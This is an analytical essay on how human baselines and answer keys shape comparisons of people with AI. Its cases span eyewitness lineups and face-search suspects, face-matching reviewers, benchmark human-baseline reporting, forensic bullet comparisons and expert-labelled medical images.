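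Hardly anyone has estimated this base rate for real lineups. Wixted and colleagues put it at 35% in Houston, which would mean about two-thirds of the suspects were innocent. They used a signal detection model, in which each face produces a stronger or weaker feeling of recognition. The witness picks the face that produces the strongest feeling if it passes a threshold, and higher thresholds correspond to greater confidence. They fitted the model by finding the mixture of guilty and innocent suspects that best explains how suspect and filler picks are distributed across confidence levels.

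Wixted and Mickes tested this method on the Ayala data as if they didn't know which lineups contained the culprit. It estimated base rates of 45% and 60%, when the true figures were 50% and 61%. That is good evidence that the method works for fair lineups, although the Houston estimate comes from far fewer witnesses. At a base rate of 35%, the witnesses in the example above would be right 87% of the time.

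Confident picks also become less accurate when fewer suspects are guilty, though the drop is smaller than for other picks. In the Ayala experiment, about 30% of participants who saw all six photographs at once picked the culprit with high confidence, and an estimated 0.65% would have picked an innocent suspect with high confidence. At these rates, a high-confidence pick of a suspect is right 98% of the time if half of suspects are guilty and 84% if a tenth are.

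A company that sells face recognition software could therefore choose almost any figure from 57% to 98% as its human baseline and call it "eyewitness accuracy". Even a direct test of witnesses against the software would be hard to interpret unless it reported separately how often guilty and innocent people were picked.

### The dispute over confident witnesses

Wixted and Wells hold that a confident identification is highly accurate if it is the witness's first and the police meet five "pristine" conditions: the lineup has only one suspect, the suspect doesn't stand out, the officer warns that the culprit may be absent, the procedure is double-blind, and the witness states their confidence immediately. They consider a hesitant identification unreliable however well the police run the lineup.

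In a survey of memory experts that Science Focus describes in *Decades of research say eyewitness testimony can't be trusted*, 90% agreed that an eyewitness's confidence can be informative if police follow best practice and record it immediately. Lindsay, Wixted and colleagues agree in *Eyewitness suspect identification* that the older view of confidence as nearly worthless needs revision.

The remaining disagreement is largely about how often the good conditions occur. US police agencies use some of the recommended procedures but not others, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Eyewitness confidence can predict accuracy of identifications, researchers find*. Recording a witness's confidence is still far from standard in the United States, and Britain has no recommendation to do it. Wixted and Mickes themselves acknowledge that most cases don't meet pristine conditions.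 They estimate that confident identifications are about 80% accurate when police show a witness only the suspect, compared with about 95% for a pristine lineup. *Reasons to Doubt the Reliability of Eyewitness Memory* (2018) accepts much of their argument but warns that researchers could now overstate witnesses' reliability as badly as they once understated it.

Researchers also disagree about the effect of poor viewing conditions. Giacona and colleagues reanalysed the confident picks in the Houston data and found that witnesses with a good view picked the suspect 87% of the time, while those with a poor view did so only 71% of the time. They concluded that a poor view makes even confident witnesses less accurate. But the other 29% of picks after a poor view were of fillers, and if the lineups were fair, innocent suspects would have drawn at most a fifth as many picks, or about 6%. At least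 92% of the confident suspect picks after a poor view would then have been correct, compared with at least 97% after a good one. Wixted and Mickes found an even smaller difference in the Ayala data, where the proportions of filler picks were similar and the accuracies were 96% and 98%.

Giacona and colleagues' data therefore don't show that confident witnesses with a poor view are often wrong about suspects. *Using live-action 360-degree video to assess the impact of exposure duration* is less favourable to Wixted's side. It tested children and adults with more realistic staged crimes and found that high confidence did not predict accuracy.

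Both sides also appeal to wrongful convictions. In 2011, the law professor Brandon Garrett reported that witnesses had confidently identified the wrong person in court in 161 of 250 convictions that DNA evidence later overturned. Science Focus says that information about the witness's initial confidence was available in 92 of the 161 cases, and that none of those witnesses had been confident at first.

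This evidence is weaker than it sounds. The Association for Psychological Science's *Test a Witness's Memory of a Suspect Only Once* reports that in almost 57% of the 161 cases, witnesses recalled a problem with their first identification, such as low confidence or picking someone else. That is about 92 cases, so Garrett's group seems to consist of the cases with a known problem. If so, it could hardly have included a witness who was confident from the start, and it gives no information about the other 69 cases.

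In a larger 2025 analysis, Wixted's team examined more than 900 exonerations that involved a mistaken identification in court and found reports of the first identification attempt in 208. In 18 of these (9%), the witness had confidently picked the innocent person. In the other 190, the witness had rejected the lineup, picked a filler or identified the suspect only hesitantly.

The analysis supports Wixted's claim that courts have ignored evidence of innocence. Mickes, Wilson and Wixted (2025), in *The cognitive science of eyewitness memory*, argue that a witness's first response often points towards a convicted person's innocence. Wixted has counted five exonerations in which a weak or negative first response helped overturn the conviction. But like the counts of forensic errors in exonerations, the 9% is not an error rate, because nobody knows how many confident first identifications were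 correct. The 208 cases may also not be typical of the 900, since defence lawyers have more reason to bring up a hesitant first identification than a confident one.

### Suspects from a face search

Police with a surveillance image of a culprit can use software to search millions of driving licence or arrest photographs for similar faces. If the culprit isn't in the database and police put the top match in a lineup, the suspect is innocent but may look more like the culprit than any filler does. The filler method assumes that this doesn't happen.

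Wixted and Wells warned in 2017 that suspects whom police find through surveillance images would be at particular risk. They considered chance resemblance extremely rare and had found no DNA exoneration case that it explained. But a face search engine is designed to find resemblance, and a larger database is more likely to contain a close lookalike.

Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images*, tested 104 students at the University of Notre Dame. Each student studied a photograph of a man, then sorted eight others by whether they showed him, repeating the task until they got it right. A minute later, the student saw a lineup of six photographs, one at a time. Some lineups included the man, and in the rest the researchers replaced him with the top match from a search of 500, 5,000 or about 24,000 police booking photographs.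 The other five photographs were the same in every lineup for a given man.

| Photographs searched | Students who picked the innocent suspect | Students who picked a filler | Average per filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 8.2% | 32.2% | 6.4% |
| 5,000 | 8.7% | 34.1% | 6.8% |
| 24,000 | 20.2% | 42.3% | 8.5% |

The filler method would have underestimated the risk to the innocent suspect only slightly with the two smaller databases. With the largest, it would have estimated the risk at 8.5%, when the true figure was 20.2%, or 2.4 times as high.

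When the culprit was in the lineup, students picked him 55% of the time. If half of suspects are guilty, a pick is right 87% of the time after a search of 500 photographs and 73% of the time after a search of 24,000. If a tenth are guilty, the figures are 43% and 23%.

The rise from 8.7% to 20.2% is statistically significant, but the second figure comes from only 21 picks in 104 lineups. The researchers ran the lineups from the largest database in a second phase, after replacing two of the six men, so differences between faces may explain part of the rise. The risk also barely changed between 500 and 5,000 photographs. Argueta and colleagues expect a larger effect in police work, where one search that led to a wrongful arrest covered about 49 million photographs. That is plausible because the top match resembled the man more closely with each larger database, but nobody has measured the effect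 on witnesses at that scale.

Argueta and colleagues also say that larger databases make witnesses more confident in their mistakes, but the evidence for this is weak. Average confidence was 6.2 out of 10 with the largest database, 5.4 with 5,000 photographs and 5.8 with 500, and only the difference between the largest database and the 5,000-photograph one is significant. The averages also include students who picked fillers, so they don't show how confident students were when they picked the innocent suspect.

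The percentages shouldn't be used as error rates for real witnesses, because the students studied photographs at close range, never saw a crime, and were shown only faces of African-American men. But the experiment does undermine the use of older error rates for suspects found through a face search. If Houston's innocent suspects had been picked 2.4 times as often as the average filler, the lower limit on correct suspect picks would have been 56% instead of 82%.

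Better fillers might reduce the problem. Wixted and Wells recommended that if police find a suspect through a surveillance image, the fillers should resemble the image too. Argueta and colleagues' fillers resembled it to some extent, ranking 21st to 25th for similarity among the remaining faces in the 5,000-photograph database, but the top match from 24,000 still drew far more picks. The study didn't test fillers who resembled the image as closely as the suspect did. Having software choose the fillers may not be enough, either. In *Is eyewitness memory better when a Face Recognition System selects the lineup* (2025), a master's thesis with 3,000 participants, lineups with fillers from a face recognition system led to more false identifications than lineups put together by people.

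A witness who picks the software's top match may not be confirming it independently, because the software chose that person for looking like the culprit and the witness may be misled by the same resemblance. In Argueta and colleagues' data, a pick multiplies the odds that the suspect is guilty by about 6.7 after a search of 500 photographs, but by only 2.7 after a search of 24,000. An Indiana law that took effect in 2026 forbids police to hold a lineup for a suspect they found through face recognition unless they have other evidence against that person.

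## Tests that give people and machines the same items

Researchers have to infer how often real witnesses are wrong, but they can show people and software the same pairs of photographs of known people and score both against the truth. The results still depend on which people take part and on whether they face the same task as the machine.

### Examiners, super-recognisers and students

Forensic facial examiners compare photographs of faces for police and courts, but researchers have seldom tested how accurate they are. *Face Recognition Accuracy of Forensic Examiners, Superrecognizers, and Face Recognition Algorithms* (2018) used a difficult matching test to compare them with facial reviewers, who do similar work more quickly, and super-recognisers, who have an unusual natural talent for faces. Fingerprint examiners and students also took the test and were less accurate than the other groups.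 Skill in comparing one kind of forensic evidence therefore doesn't seem to carry over fully to another. Individual scores varied widely. The best of the four algorithms tested, from 2017, scored above the median facial examiner.

A developer can make the same algorithm look better or worse by choosing a different group of people. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* gives average scores for three groups on two tests:

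| Test | Students | Forensic examiners | Super-recognisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether two images show the same person | 82% | 90% | 97% |
| Checking a list of candidates from a face search | 46% | 69% | 76% |

An algorithm that scored 93% on the first test would score higher than the examiners but lower than the super-recognisers. But only seven super-recognisers took part, and their lead over the examiners could easily be due to chance. The second test imitates the work of passport officers who use face recognition software to look for identity fraud. All three groups scored much lower on it, so a human baseline from pairs of photographs may be a poor predictor of how well people check the results of a search.

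The groups also differ in how they use a rating scale. In *Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers* (Hahn, Tang and colleagues, 2022), examiners used all seven points between "different" and "same", while super-recognisers mostly gave highly confident answers. A developer who wants yes/no answers has to decide how to treat ratings in the middle of the scale, and that decision will affect examiners' results more. Scoring a firearms examiner's inconclusive answers poses much the same problem.

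Dobolyi, Greenspan and colleagues (2026), in *The influence of face recognition ability and race*, compared six commercial and open-source face recognition systems with nearly 4,000 people, who judged how similar faces were and also took a standard face recognition test. The systems agreed most with the people who scored highest on that test, according to CU Boulder Today's *Think a human reviewer can catch an AI mistake?* (2026). Roddel (2026), in *Is AI better at recognizing faces than you are?*, reports that better recognisers matched the software's judgements at least 15% more often.

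This doesn't show that the software and the best recognisers compare faces in the same way, because they could agree more simply by both being usually right. Suppose the software is right about 95% of pairs, and its errors are independent of people's. It will agree with someone who is right 95% of the time on 90.5% of pairs, and with someone who is right 80% of the time on 77%, so the better recogniser agrees with it about 18% more often. Dobolyi and colleagues measured judgements of similarity, not yes/no answers, so the calculation only illustrates how a difference of this size could arise without a shared method.

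Ahmed Abbasi, one of the researchers, said that if AI is the benchmark for good recognition, a large part of the population isn't very good at it. This reverses the usual problem by treating the software as the answer key, so people would be marked wrong when they avoided its mistakes. Dobolyi gave safer advice when he told CU Boulder Today that human reviewers, like AI models, need their skill at the task measured.

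### Reviewers who check an algorithm's matches

Organisations often rely on a person to catch software errors. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) tested 801 untrained people on false matches from four commercial algorithms.

A face recognition algorithm gives each pair of photographs a similarity score and returns a match if the score passes a threshold. A higher threshold produces fewer false matches. For each algorithm, the researchers found the thresholds at which it wrongly matched one in 1,000, one in 10,000, one in 100,000 and one in a million pairs of different people. They then searched almost nine million pairs for false matches that passed one threshold but not the next, and kept the three with the highest scores in each of the three intervals. Each reviewer saw these nine false matches from one algorithm, mixed with three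 pairs that showed the same person.

Reviewers accepted 8.5% of the false matches from the lowest interval and 21% of those from the highest. The share they missed therefore more than doubled, while detection fell from 91.5% to 79%. Edakoth and colleagues mistakenly write at one point that detection fell by more than half.

A stricter threshold still leaves fewer false matches after human review, even though reviewers catch a smaller share of the algorithm's mistakes. In a million comparisons of different people, an algorithm set to one false match in 1,000 makes about 1,000 false matches, and reviewers who accept 8.5% of them leave about 85. An algorithm set to one in 100,000 makes about ten, and reviewers who accept 21% of them leave about two.

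Reviewers also rejected 33% of the true matches, if "I am not sure" counts as a rejection. If an algorithm declared 1,000 matches and 990 were right, reviewers with these error rates would catch about eight of the ten false matches and reject 327 true ones. They would probably reject fewer true matches in practice, because the researchers had picked the true matches with the lowest similarity scores. Most pairs in the test also showed different people, which may have encouraged reviewers to answer "different".

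Edakoth and colleagues rightly don't treat this experiment as a contest between people and an algorithm. They chose the non-matching pairs because the algorithm had got them wrong, so it scores zero on them and anyone who rejects even one does better. A test made up of people's mistakes would favour the algorithm in the same way.

Reviewers also accepted nearly twice as many false matches from some algorithms as from others, although the algorithms were about equally accurate. Edakoth and colleagues suggest that buyers take this into account. But each algorithm supplied only three false matches per interval, so one exceptional pair of lookalikes could explain much of the difference. Recruiting more people can't make up for having few items, as in the firearms studies that used few guns.

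The test was easier for reviewers than their ordinary work would be, because all the photographs were of high quality and nobody told the reviewers that an algorithm had already declared a match. But trained examiners would probably have caught more of the errors.

### Matching a photograph and remembering a face

The reviewers could look back and forth between two faces for as long as they liked. An eyewitness sees only one of the faces and must compare it with a memory, which may be poor because the witness saw the culprit briefly, from the side or in bad light. A test that asks software to compare two visible faces and people to compare one face with a memory therefore gives them the same faces but different tasks.

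Psychologists ran a test of this kind with 237 people and FaceNet, an open-source face recognition program. The people watched six surveillance videos of real crimes. After each one, they spent about 75 seconds on an unrelated task and then tried to find the culprit in a lineup of six photographs. In some lineups, an innocent person who looked similar replaced the culprit. FaceNet compared the face in each frame of the video with each photograph in the lineup.

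| | Picked the culprit when present | Picked the innocent suspect when the culprit was absent | Correct suspect picks if half of suspects are guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, clear videos | 34% | 15% | 69% |
| People, unclear videos | 24% | 28% | 46% |
| FaceNet, clear videos | 43% | 11% | 80% |
| FaceNet, unclear videos | 39% | 15% | 72% |

FaceNet did better than people, especially with the unclear videos. After watching those, people picked the innocent lookalike more often than the culprit. The researchers acknowledged that the people had the harder job. To test whether FaceNet is better at recognising faces, they would have had to show people the video frames and the lineup side by side. Comparing those people with the ones who relied on memory would show how much of the gap was due to forgetting.

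The unequal test could still help police who have both a video and a witness and want to know which is more likely to lead them to the culprit. For that purpose, it doesn't matter that the software's task is easier. If nobody filmed the crime, the software has nothing to compare, so its score is irrelevant.

The percentages also measure different things, shares of lineup decisions for people and shares of video frames for FaceNet. Frames from the same video resemble one another, so they provide far less evidence than the same number of separate crimes would. Each combination of picture quality and culprit's race had only one video, and in one video with a Black culprit, his face was unusually prominent. The results could be quite different with six other videos.

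FaceNet had previously scored over 99% on a standard collection of photographs, so its accuracy, like a witness's, depends on the conditions. In the crime videos, its strongest matches were all correct, and people's confident picks were more accurate than their hesitant ones. A fair comparison would therefore report accuracy at each level of confidence for both FaceNet and people.

### One set of questions, four human baselines

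Differences in a test can decide whether a machine beats people even when they are much smaller than the difference between FaceNet and the witnesses. Kang and colleagues kept the questions the same and varied how people saw them. They took 96 questions about images from each of ten existing benchmark sets and reduced each question to a choice between two answers. The 153 participants gave 35,136 answers. Of these people, 100 took part online, 20 in person, and 33 in a follow-up that restored the original answer options.

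The image appeared either for 80 milliseconds, which is generally too short for an eye movement, or until the participant chose to continue. People saw the question either only after the image or both before and after it. The table gives the accuracy of the online participants.

| Image shown | Question shown | Human accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 80 milliseconds | After the image | 66.9% |
| 80 milliseconds | Before and after | 68.7% |
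| As long as they liked | After the image | 75.8% |
| As long as they liked | Before and after | 81.0% |

Thirteen of the 20 AI models beat people in the first condition, and six did in the last. For the seven that beat people in the first condition but not the last, whether a claim of superhuman performance is true depends on how long people saw the image and when they read the question. The gap between conditions was 14 points overall and 24 points on one of the ten sets, RealWorldQA, which has questions about everyday scenes.

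The number of answer options had a similar effect. Restoring the original two to five options on 192 questions lowered human accuracy in the easiest condition from 73.6% to 57.8%. Guessing explains most of this drop. If people knew 47.2% of the answers and guessed the rest, they would score 73.6% with two options and about 60% with four. Giving people two options and a model four would therefore make the people look better even with no difference in knowledge.

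Even the 81% baseline may underrate people, because they couldn't zoom in. V\*, a set of questions about small details in large images, has a published human score of 99%, but Kang and colleagues' participants scored only 61% on their sample of it. The published score covers the whole set in its original format, so the two aren't strictly comparable, but the 38-point gap is large. Most people got one V\* question wrong in every viewing condition, while 13 of the 14 models that read the image and question together got it right.

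Three question sets, including V\* and RealWorldQA, supplied 30% of all the questions but 76% of those that strong models got right and most people got wrong. These sets contain small targets that participants may have been unable to make out on their screens, so some of the models' advantage could come from seeing the images in more detail. A test of Qwen2.5-7B, one of the six models that beat people in the easiest condition, supports this explanation. When the researchers greatly reduced the detail it received from each image, its accuracy fell from 88% to 76%, below the human score.

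Kang and colleagues also checked whether models and people miss the same questions. If its errors were random, a model called SigLIP, given its accuracy, should have disagreed with the majority of the people who glimpsed the image on about 430 of the 960 questions. It disagreed on about 370. Each question had two possible answers, so each additional shared error removes two disagreements. SigLIP therefore shared about 30 more errors with these people than chance would produce.

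SigLIP processes the image before it receives the question, and its errors overlapped most with those of people who saw the image only briefly. The most accurate models process the image and question together, and their errors were closer to those of people who took their time. Some overlap is inevitable because some questions are hard for both people and models. But after the researchers adjusted for difficulty and each model's accuracy, the strongest models' errors still resembled those of the unhurried viewers more than expected. An organisation would naturally choose such viewers to check a model's answers, but they are somewhat more likely than chance to miss its mistakes.

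The overlap was modest, and four to nine people answered each question in each condition, so the results for any single model are uncertain. But the results together show that a model can score well above people and still share some of their errors. The most accurate model, Gemini-3.8-Flash, scored 93.5%, and its errors overlapped most with those of people in the easiest condition.

Simulating the people with a model didn't work, though it would be cheaper than recruiting them. Kang and colleagues asked 12 models to predict how a person would answer in each viewing condition. The instructions changed between 9% and 60% of the models' answers, but the models' accuracy varied by at most three points between conditions, compared with 14 for people. The changes did not bring the predictions closer to what people in that condition had answered.

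### Rules for reporting a human baseline

Readers can seldom tell how a published human baseline was produced. Of the 101 benchmark reports that Kang and colleagues audited, 52 had no human baseline and another 28 gave a human score without the number of participants. Only one report mentioned a time limit, and only one gave the screen resolution. Nobody could repeat the original tests from these reports, though the audit doesn't show that the tests were careless.

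Kang and colleagues recommend showing people the question first, letting them look for as long as they like, and giving people and models the same items, answer options and scoring. Evaluators should also let people zoom in when details matter, or state that the display limited the human score.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* gives similar guidance for tests of chemical and biological knowledge. Developers who follow it report how long people had, what tools they could use, how they were paid and how much time they spent on a typical question. They give a margin of error for the human score and disclose anything about recruitment that could bias that score, such as taking all the experts from one research group. If there is no human baseline, they explain why and provide another comparison.

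Participants' pay and time limits matter because bored or rushed people score lower, which makes a model look more capable. That helps a company selling a diagnostic tool but hurts one trying to show that its model knows less than a weapons expert.

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the standard to three reports that AI companies had published in spring 2025, before the standard existed. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model's scores only with those of earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, Gemini 2.5 Pro was ahead of the experts on three of the six tests and roughly level on the others.

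Reed and colleagues point out a flaw in even this improved comparison. On a virology test, the experts had to find every correct answer to a question, but Gemini only had to choose one. OpenAI's o3 scored 59% on the single-answer version and 44% on the harder one, so a comparison of its 59% with the experts' score on the harder version would partly reflect the difference between the tests.

In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published *Best Practice*, a guide for outside evaluators rather than developers. The network has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. The guide says that human baselines help people judge whether a score is strong or weak, and that they should be validated and statistically robust. It doesn't explain how to validate them, and it leaves tests that need specialist knowledge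 to other documents.

The guide also recommends checking automated graders against human judgements on a representative sample. This treats the human judgements as correct, but the guide doesn't recommend measuring how often they are wrong. An evaluator could follow this advice and still end up with an automated grader that repeats the humans' mistakes.

### Typical experts and the best expert

Full disclosure of how a test was run doesn't settle which people to compare with a machine. Suppose a company tests a diagnostic program on cases of rare disease that had puzzled doctors at several hospitals. The program names the right disease in 70% of cases, while general practitioners would do so in 30% and specialists in the relevant field in 65%. If the company tested only general practitioners, it could truthfully say that its program is more than twice as accurate as the doctors it tested.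 But a general practitioner would normally refer such patients to a specialist, so the 30% measures general practitioners on work they don't normally do. It also doesn't measure their accuracy with ordinary patients, on whom they might do as well as the program or better.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) uses a much more demanding baseline. It tests how well people and AI models design experiments and interpret the results on eight machine-learning tasks. The person or model proposes an experiment, a separate AI system writes and runs the code, and the person or model decides what to try next. People and models get the same budget of 40 hours on one powerful graphics processor. The final score depends on how well the solution works on data that the person or model never saw, so scoring doesn't rely on answers supplied by the experts.

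The 24 experts had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Jaffe and Sherburn paid each of them to read about the field for 4 to 16 hours before starting. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the human baseline. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 reached the baseline scores with 2.3 times less computing time on average (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

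When the baseline is the best attempt, it rises with the number of people who try. If experts' results follow a bell curve, the best of two will on average be 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, the best of three 0.85, and the best of ten 1.54. So recruiting more experts makes the baseline harder to beat, even if the new ones are no better than the old. Part of the increase is luck, since the winner of a single round may have happened on a good idea early.

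Each model's result, by contrast, was an average over six attempts at each task. A model that equalled the baseline would therefore do as well on an average attempt as the best expert did, and would probably be better than a typical expert. Someone who reads only that Opus 5.5 "exceeds the expert baseline" could easily underestimate the result.

Comparing people and models by cost would favour the models even more. An expert's attempt cost about $9,123 on average, including computing, and an attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282. For the price of one expert attempt, a laboratory could run Opus 5.5 about 32 times and keep the solution that scored best on its own checks.

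Other features of the test may have helped the models. Experts couldn't use AI to design experiments or interpret results, as they may now do in their work. The tasks also gave quick, clear scores, which much real research doesn't. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, an earlier model, Opus 5.0, went from needing slightly less computing time than the experts to needing almost twice as much. But the experts had never tried that version, so this result compares a model that couldn't see its scores with people who could. Jaffe and Sherburn treat it as a lower limit on the model's performance relative to experts under equal conditions. With only four tasks, the drop was also not statistically significant.

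An overall score can also hide skills in which people are ahead. In the records that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a result was real. A laboratory that replaced its experts because of the overall score might lose this practice without noticing.

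### When the known answer is wrong

All these tests rely on the researchers knowing the right answers. In *Interactive Visualization Framework for Forensic Bullet Comparisons*, Rethwisch and Hofmann (2025) describe a case in which they did not know them. They were using a program to compare scans of bullets from the Houston Forensic Science Center, 40 from each of 13 pistol barrels.

Each of these bullets carries six strips of fine scratches from the inside of the barrel. The program measures the heights of the scratches across each strip, slides the measurements from two strips past each other to find the best fit, and calculates how strongly they correlate. Two bullets give 36 pairs of strips. If the same barrel fired both, only six pairs should fit well, so the program subtracts the average correlation of the other 30 from that of the six.

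Six bullets labelled as coming from barrel D scored well against one another but poorly against the barrel's other bullets, so the program seemed to be missing true matches. Rethwisch and Hofmann wondered whether someone had scanned the grooves between the strips by mistake, but new scans of the grooves scored even worse. They then rescanned the correct strips on two of the six bullets and on two bullets that had caused no trouble. The new scans matched the rest of barrel D well, so the old scans were at fault.

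Rethwisch and Hofmann compared one of the old scans with a bullet from each of the other 12 barrels to find out where the old scans came from. It strongly matched the bullet from barrel C and didn't match any of the others. The old scans were also consistent with the rest of barrel C's bullets. They concluded that someone had labelled six scans from barrel C as barrel D.

This conclusion was based on the program's own scores and would be circular if they were the only evidence. The rescans make the case much stronger, because two scans of the same bullet should agree whichever barrel fired it.

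Six wrong labels can noticeably distort a program's measured error rates. The collection contains 10,140 pairs of bullets from the same barrel and 124,800 pairs from different barrels. A perfect program would appear to miss 204 matches, because each of the six mislabeled scans would fail to match the 34 bullets that really came from barrel D. It would also appear to make 240 false matches, because each of the six would match the 40 bullets from barrel C. Its measured false negative rate would be 2.0% and its false positive rate 0.2%, similar to the error rates that many studies report for human examiners.

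Rethwisch and Hofmann found the mistake because the program's scores looked wrong. Nobody would have had the same reason to check a wrong label that agreed with the program, for example if the program had matched two bullets from different barrels that were mislabelled as coming from the same one. Correcting labels only when the program disagrees with them can therefore make the program seem more accurate than it is. If human examiners took the same test, the developer would also have to recheck the labels behind the examiners' apparent errors and a sample of the items that everyone seemed to get right.

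## Studies that use expert judgement as the answer key

Rethwisch and Hofmann still had the bullets, so they could check a doubtful label by scanning them again. Researchers who test AI on medical images often have only the images, so they use experts' readings of them as the answer key. Alkhattab and Bokhary (2026), in *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, examined 44 studies of AI that looks for inflammation around the tip of a tooth's root, usually caused by infection. In 33 of them, the answer key was a human reading of the same image that the AI had analysed. Eight used independent evidence, two combined a reading with other information, and one didn't explain where its answers came from. The search for studies wasn't designed to be representative, so these proportions may not hold for the whole field.

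Ordinary dental X-rays are a poor basis for an answer key. In one series, researchers X-rayed 67 teeth in jaws from human cadavers, asked several people to read the images, and then examined the tissue under a microscope. The table gives the share of confirmed disease that the readers found. Cone-beam CT is a three-dimensional X-ray scan.

| Image | Sensitivity against tissue |
|---|---|
| One view, film | 16% |
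| One view, digital | 27% |
| Film, with views from more than one angle | 37% |
| Digital, with views from more than one angle | 38% |
| Cone-beam CT | 89% |

A study of dogs found a higher sensitivity for ordinary X-rays, 77%, and 91% for cone-beam CT. Nobody has measured the sensitivity of ordinary X-rays against tissue in living patients, so it could be well above 38% in a dental practice. One study of 1,508 teeth in patients estimated it at 55%, but it used cone-beam CT as the reference, which also misses some disease.

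Readers miss some of this disease because it doesn't show on an X-ray. In a computer simulation based on a human jaw, damage confined to the spongy inner bone was invisible on an X-ray if it was smaller than 1 mm at an incisor or 3 mm at a molar. Other readers of the same X-ray would miss it too. Two specialists who read 1,717 X-rays disagreed about 22% of the teeth, but even if they had agreed about every tooth, they could both have missed disease.

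### What the reported accuracy measures

When the answer key is an expert's reading of the same image, an AI's reported sensitivity is the share of the expert's positive findings that the AI also made. Suppose 100 of 1,000 teeth are diseased, and the expert finds 27 of them and never calls a healthy tooth diseased. An AI flags 24 of those 27 teeth and 19 of the other 973. Its sensitivity is about 90% and its specificity is 98% when scored against the expert.

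Its true sensitivity depends on the 19 extra teeth. If they are all healthy, the AI has found 24% of the disease, and if they are all diseased, it has found 43%. Alkhattab and Bokhary assume that the AI is no more likely to flag a diseased tooth that the reader missed than any other tooth the reader called healthy. On that assumption, the true sensitivity is

0.90 × 0.27 + 0.02 × 0.73 = 0.26

They present the 26% as a scenario, not a correction to any published result, because the assumption may be false for a real AI.

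Another AI might flag the same 24 teeth plus 36 diseased teeth that the reader missed, and no healthy ones, thus finding 60% of the disease. Scored against the reader, its sensitivity would again be about 90%, but its specificity would fall to 96% because the 36 correct findings would count as mistakes. A dentist who compared the published figures would choose the first AI, which finds less than half as much disease.

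An AI could detect disease that human readers miss. In one study, measurements of image texture distinguished healthy areas from areas where cone-beam CT showed disease that readers couldn't see on the X-ray. But training on human readings teaches an AI to ignore such traces, because those teeth are labelled healthy.

Researchers have tested one commercial family of dental AI against both kinds of answer key. Its sensitivity was 92.3% when the answers came from two people's readings of the same X-rays, and 47.9% when they came from two specialists' readings of cone-beam CT scans. Clinicians' sensitivity in the second study was 65.3%, so the AI missed disease that people could see. The difference between the AI's two results is only suggestive, since the first study covered 60 teeth and the two studies differed in patients and design. But it is what one would expect if the AI made many of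 the same errors as the people who read the X-rays for the first answer key.

In 11 of the 44 studies, the AI analysed cone-beam CT scans. None of those studies had an answer key that was independent of the scans, so the better images didn't solve the problem of unknown expert error.

The labels can also record a sign of the disease rather than the disease itself. Readers usually mark a dark area around the root, which can be caused by infection of the tooth but also by cysts and tumours. In a series of 1,611 such areas, 5.6% had a cause other than infection of the tooth, and among 236 surgical biopsies the share was 42.4%. If an AI correctly reported a dark area in one of these cases and the dentist took the report as a diagnosis of infection, the diagnosis would be wrong.

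### One set of decisions, two answer keys

An answer key can also change whether AI appears to help people. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) asked 51 Hungarian high-school students to look for arthritis in 50 knee X-rays. Each student judged all the X-rays once alone and once with an AI, 28 days apart. The researchers randomised which session came first. In the AI session, students gave an initial answer, saw the AI's answer, and could then change their own. The researchers chose a mediocre AI so that students would sometimes have reason to reject its advice.

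The original answers were the labels in the public collection that supplied the X-rays. The AI had been trained on other labelled X-rays from that collection, and it agreed with the collection's labels on 35 of the 50 test images. To make an independent answer key, one radiologist and two radiologists in training graded the images without seeing the labels, the AI's answers or one another's grades, then discussed their disagreements. The main analysis under their key left out the 23 images they placed in a doubtful category between healthy and arthritic.

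The table shows the effect of AI help on the students' answers. The odds ratio compares the odds of a correct answer with and without AI help, so a ratio of 1 means the AI made no difference.

| Answer key | Images scored | Odds ratio | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection's labels | All 50 | 1.23 | 0.002 |
| Panel, doubtful images left out | 27 | 1.16 | 0.178 |
| Panel, doubtful images counted as healthy | All 50 | 1.02 | 0.841 |
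| Panel, doubtful images counted as arthritic | All 50 | 1.11 | 0.271 |
| Collection's labels, same images as the panel's main analysis | 27 | 1.14 | 0.087 |
| Collection's labels, doubtful images only | 23 | 1.37 | below 0.001 |

AI help raised the students' accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3% when scored against the collection's labels, and from 78.4% to 80.8% when scored against the panel's key. The second gain could be due to chance. Both scores against the panel's key look high partly because 21 of the 27 remaining images showed arthritis, so a student who always answered "arthritis" would have scored 77.8%.

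Much of the difference between the two results comes from leaving out images rather than changing labels. On the 27 clear images, the collection's labels and the panel's give almost the same odds ratio. The AI's apparent benefit was largest on the 23 images that the panel couldn't classify, where the AI steered students towards the collection's label. The two rows that keep all 50 images test relabelling better, and in both the benefit is smaller and no longer significant.

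The AI probably helped the students a little. Baltay and colleagues compared the students' answers before and after they saw the AI's. By the panel's key, 61 wrong answers became right and 40 right answers became wrong. By the collection's labels, across all 50 images, 184 wrong answers became right and 59 right answers became wrong.

The data don't support the idea that the AI had learned the collection's mistakes and passed them on to the students. The AI agreed with the collection on 17 of the 28 images where the panel did not (61%), compared with 18 of the other 22 (82%). The researchers also selected the images to give the AI a fixed mixture of errors, so the sample can't show how often it repeats labelling mistakes in general.

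The study does not show that the panel was right either. The panel members' independent grades had a kappa of only 0.18, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The members also tended to grade the disease as more severe than the collection's graders had. Baltay and colleagues therefore claim only that the conclusion depends on the answer key. A side result also depended on the key, since extraverted students were significantly less accurate when scored against the collection's labels but not when scored against the panel's.

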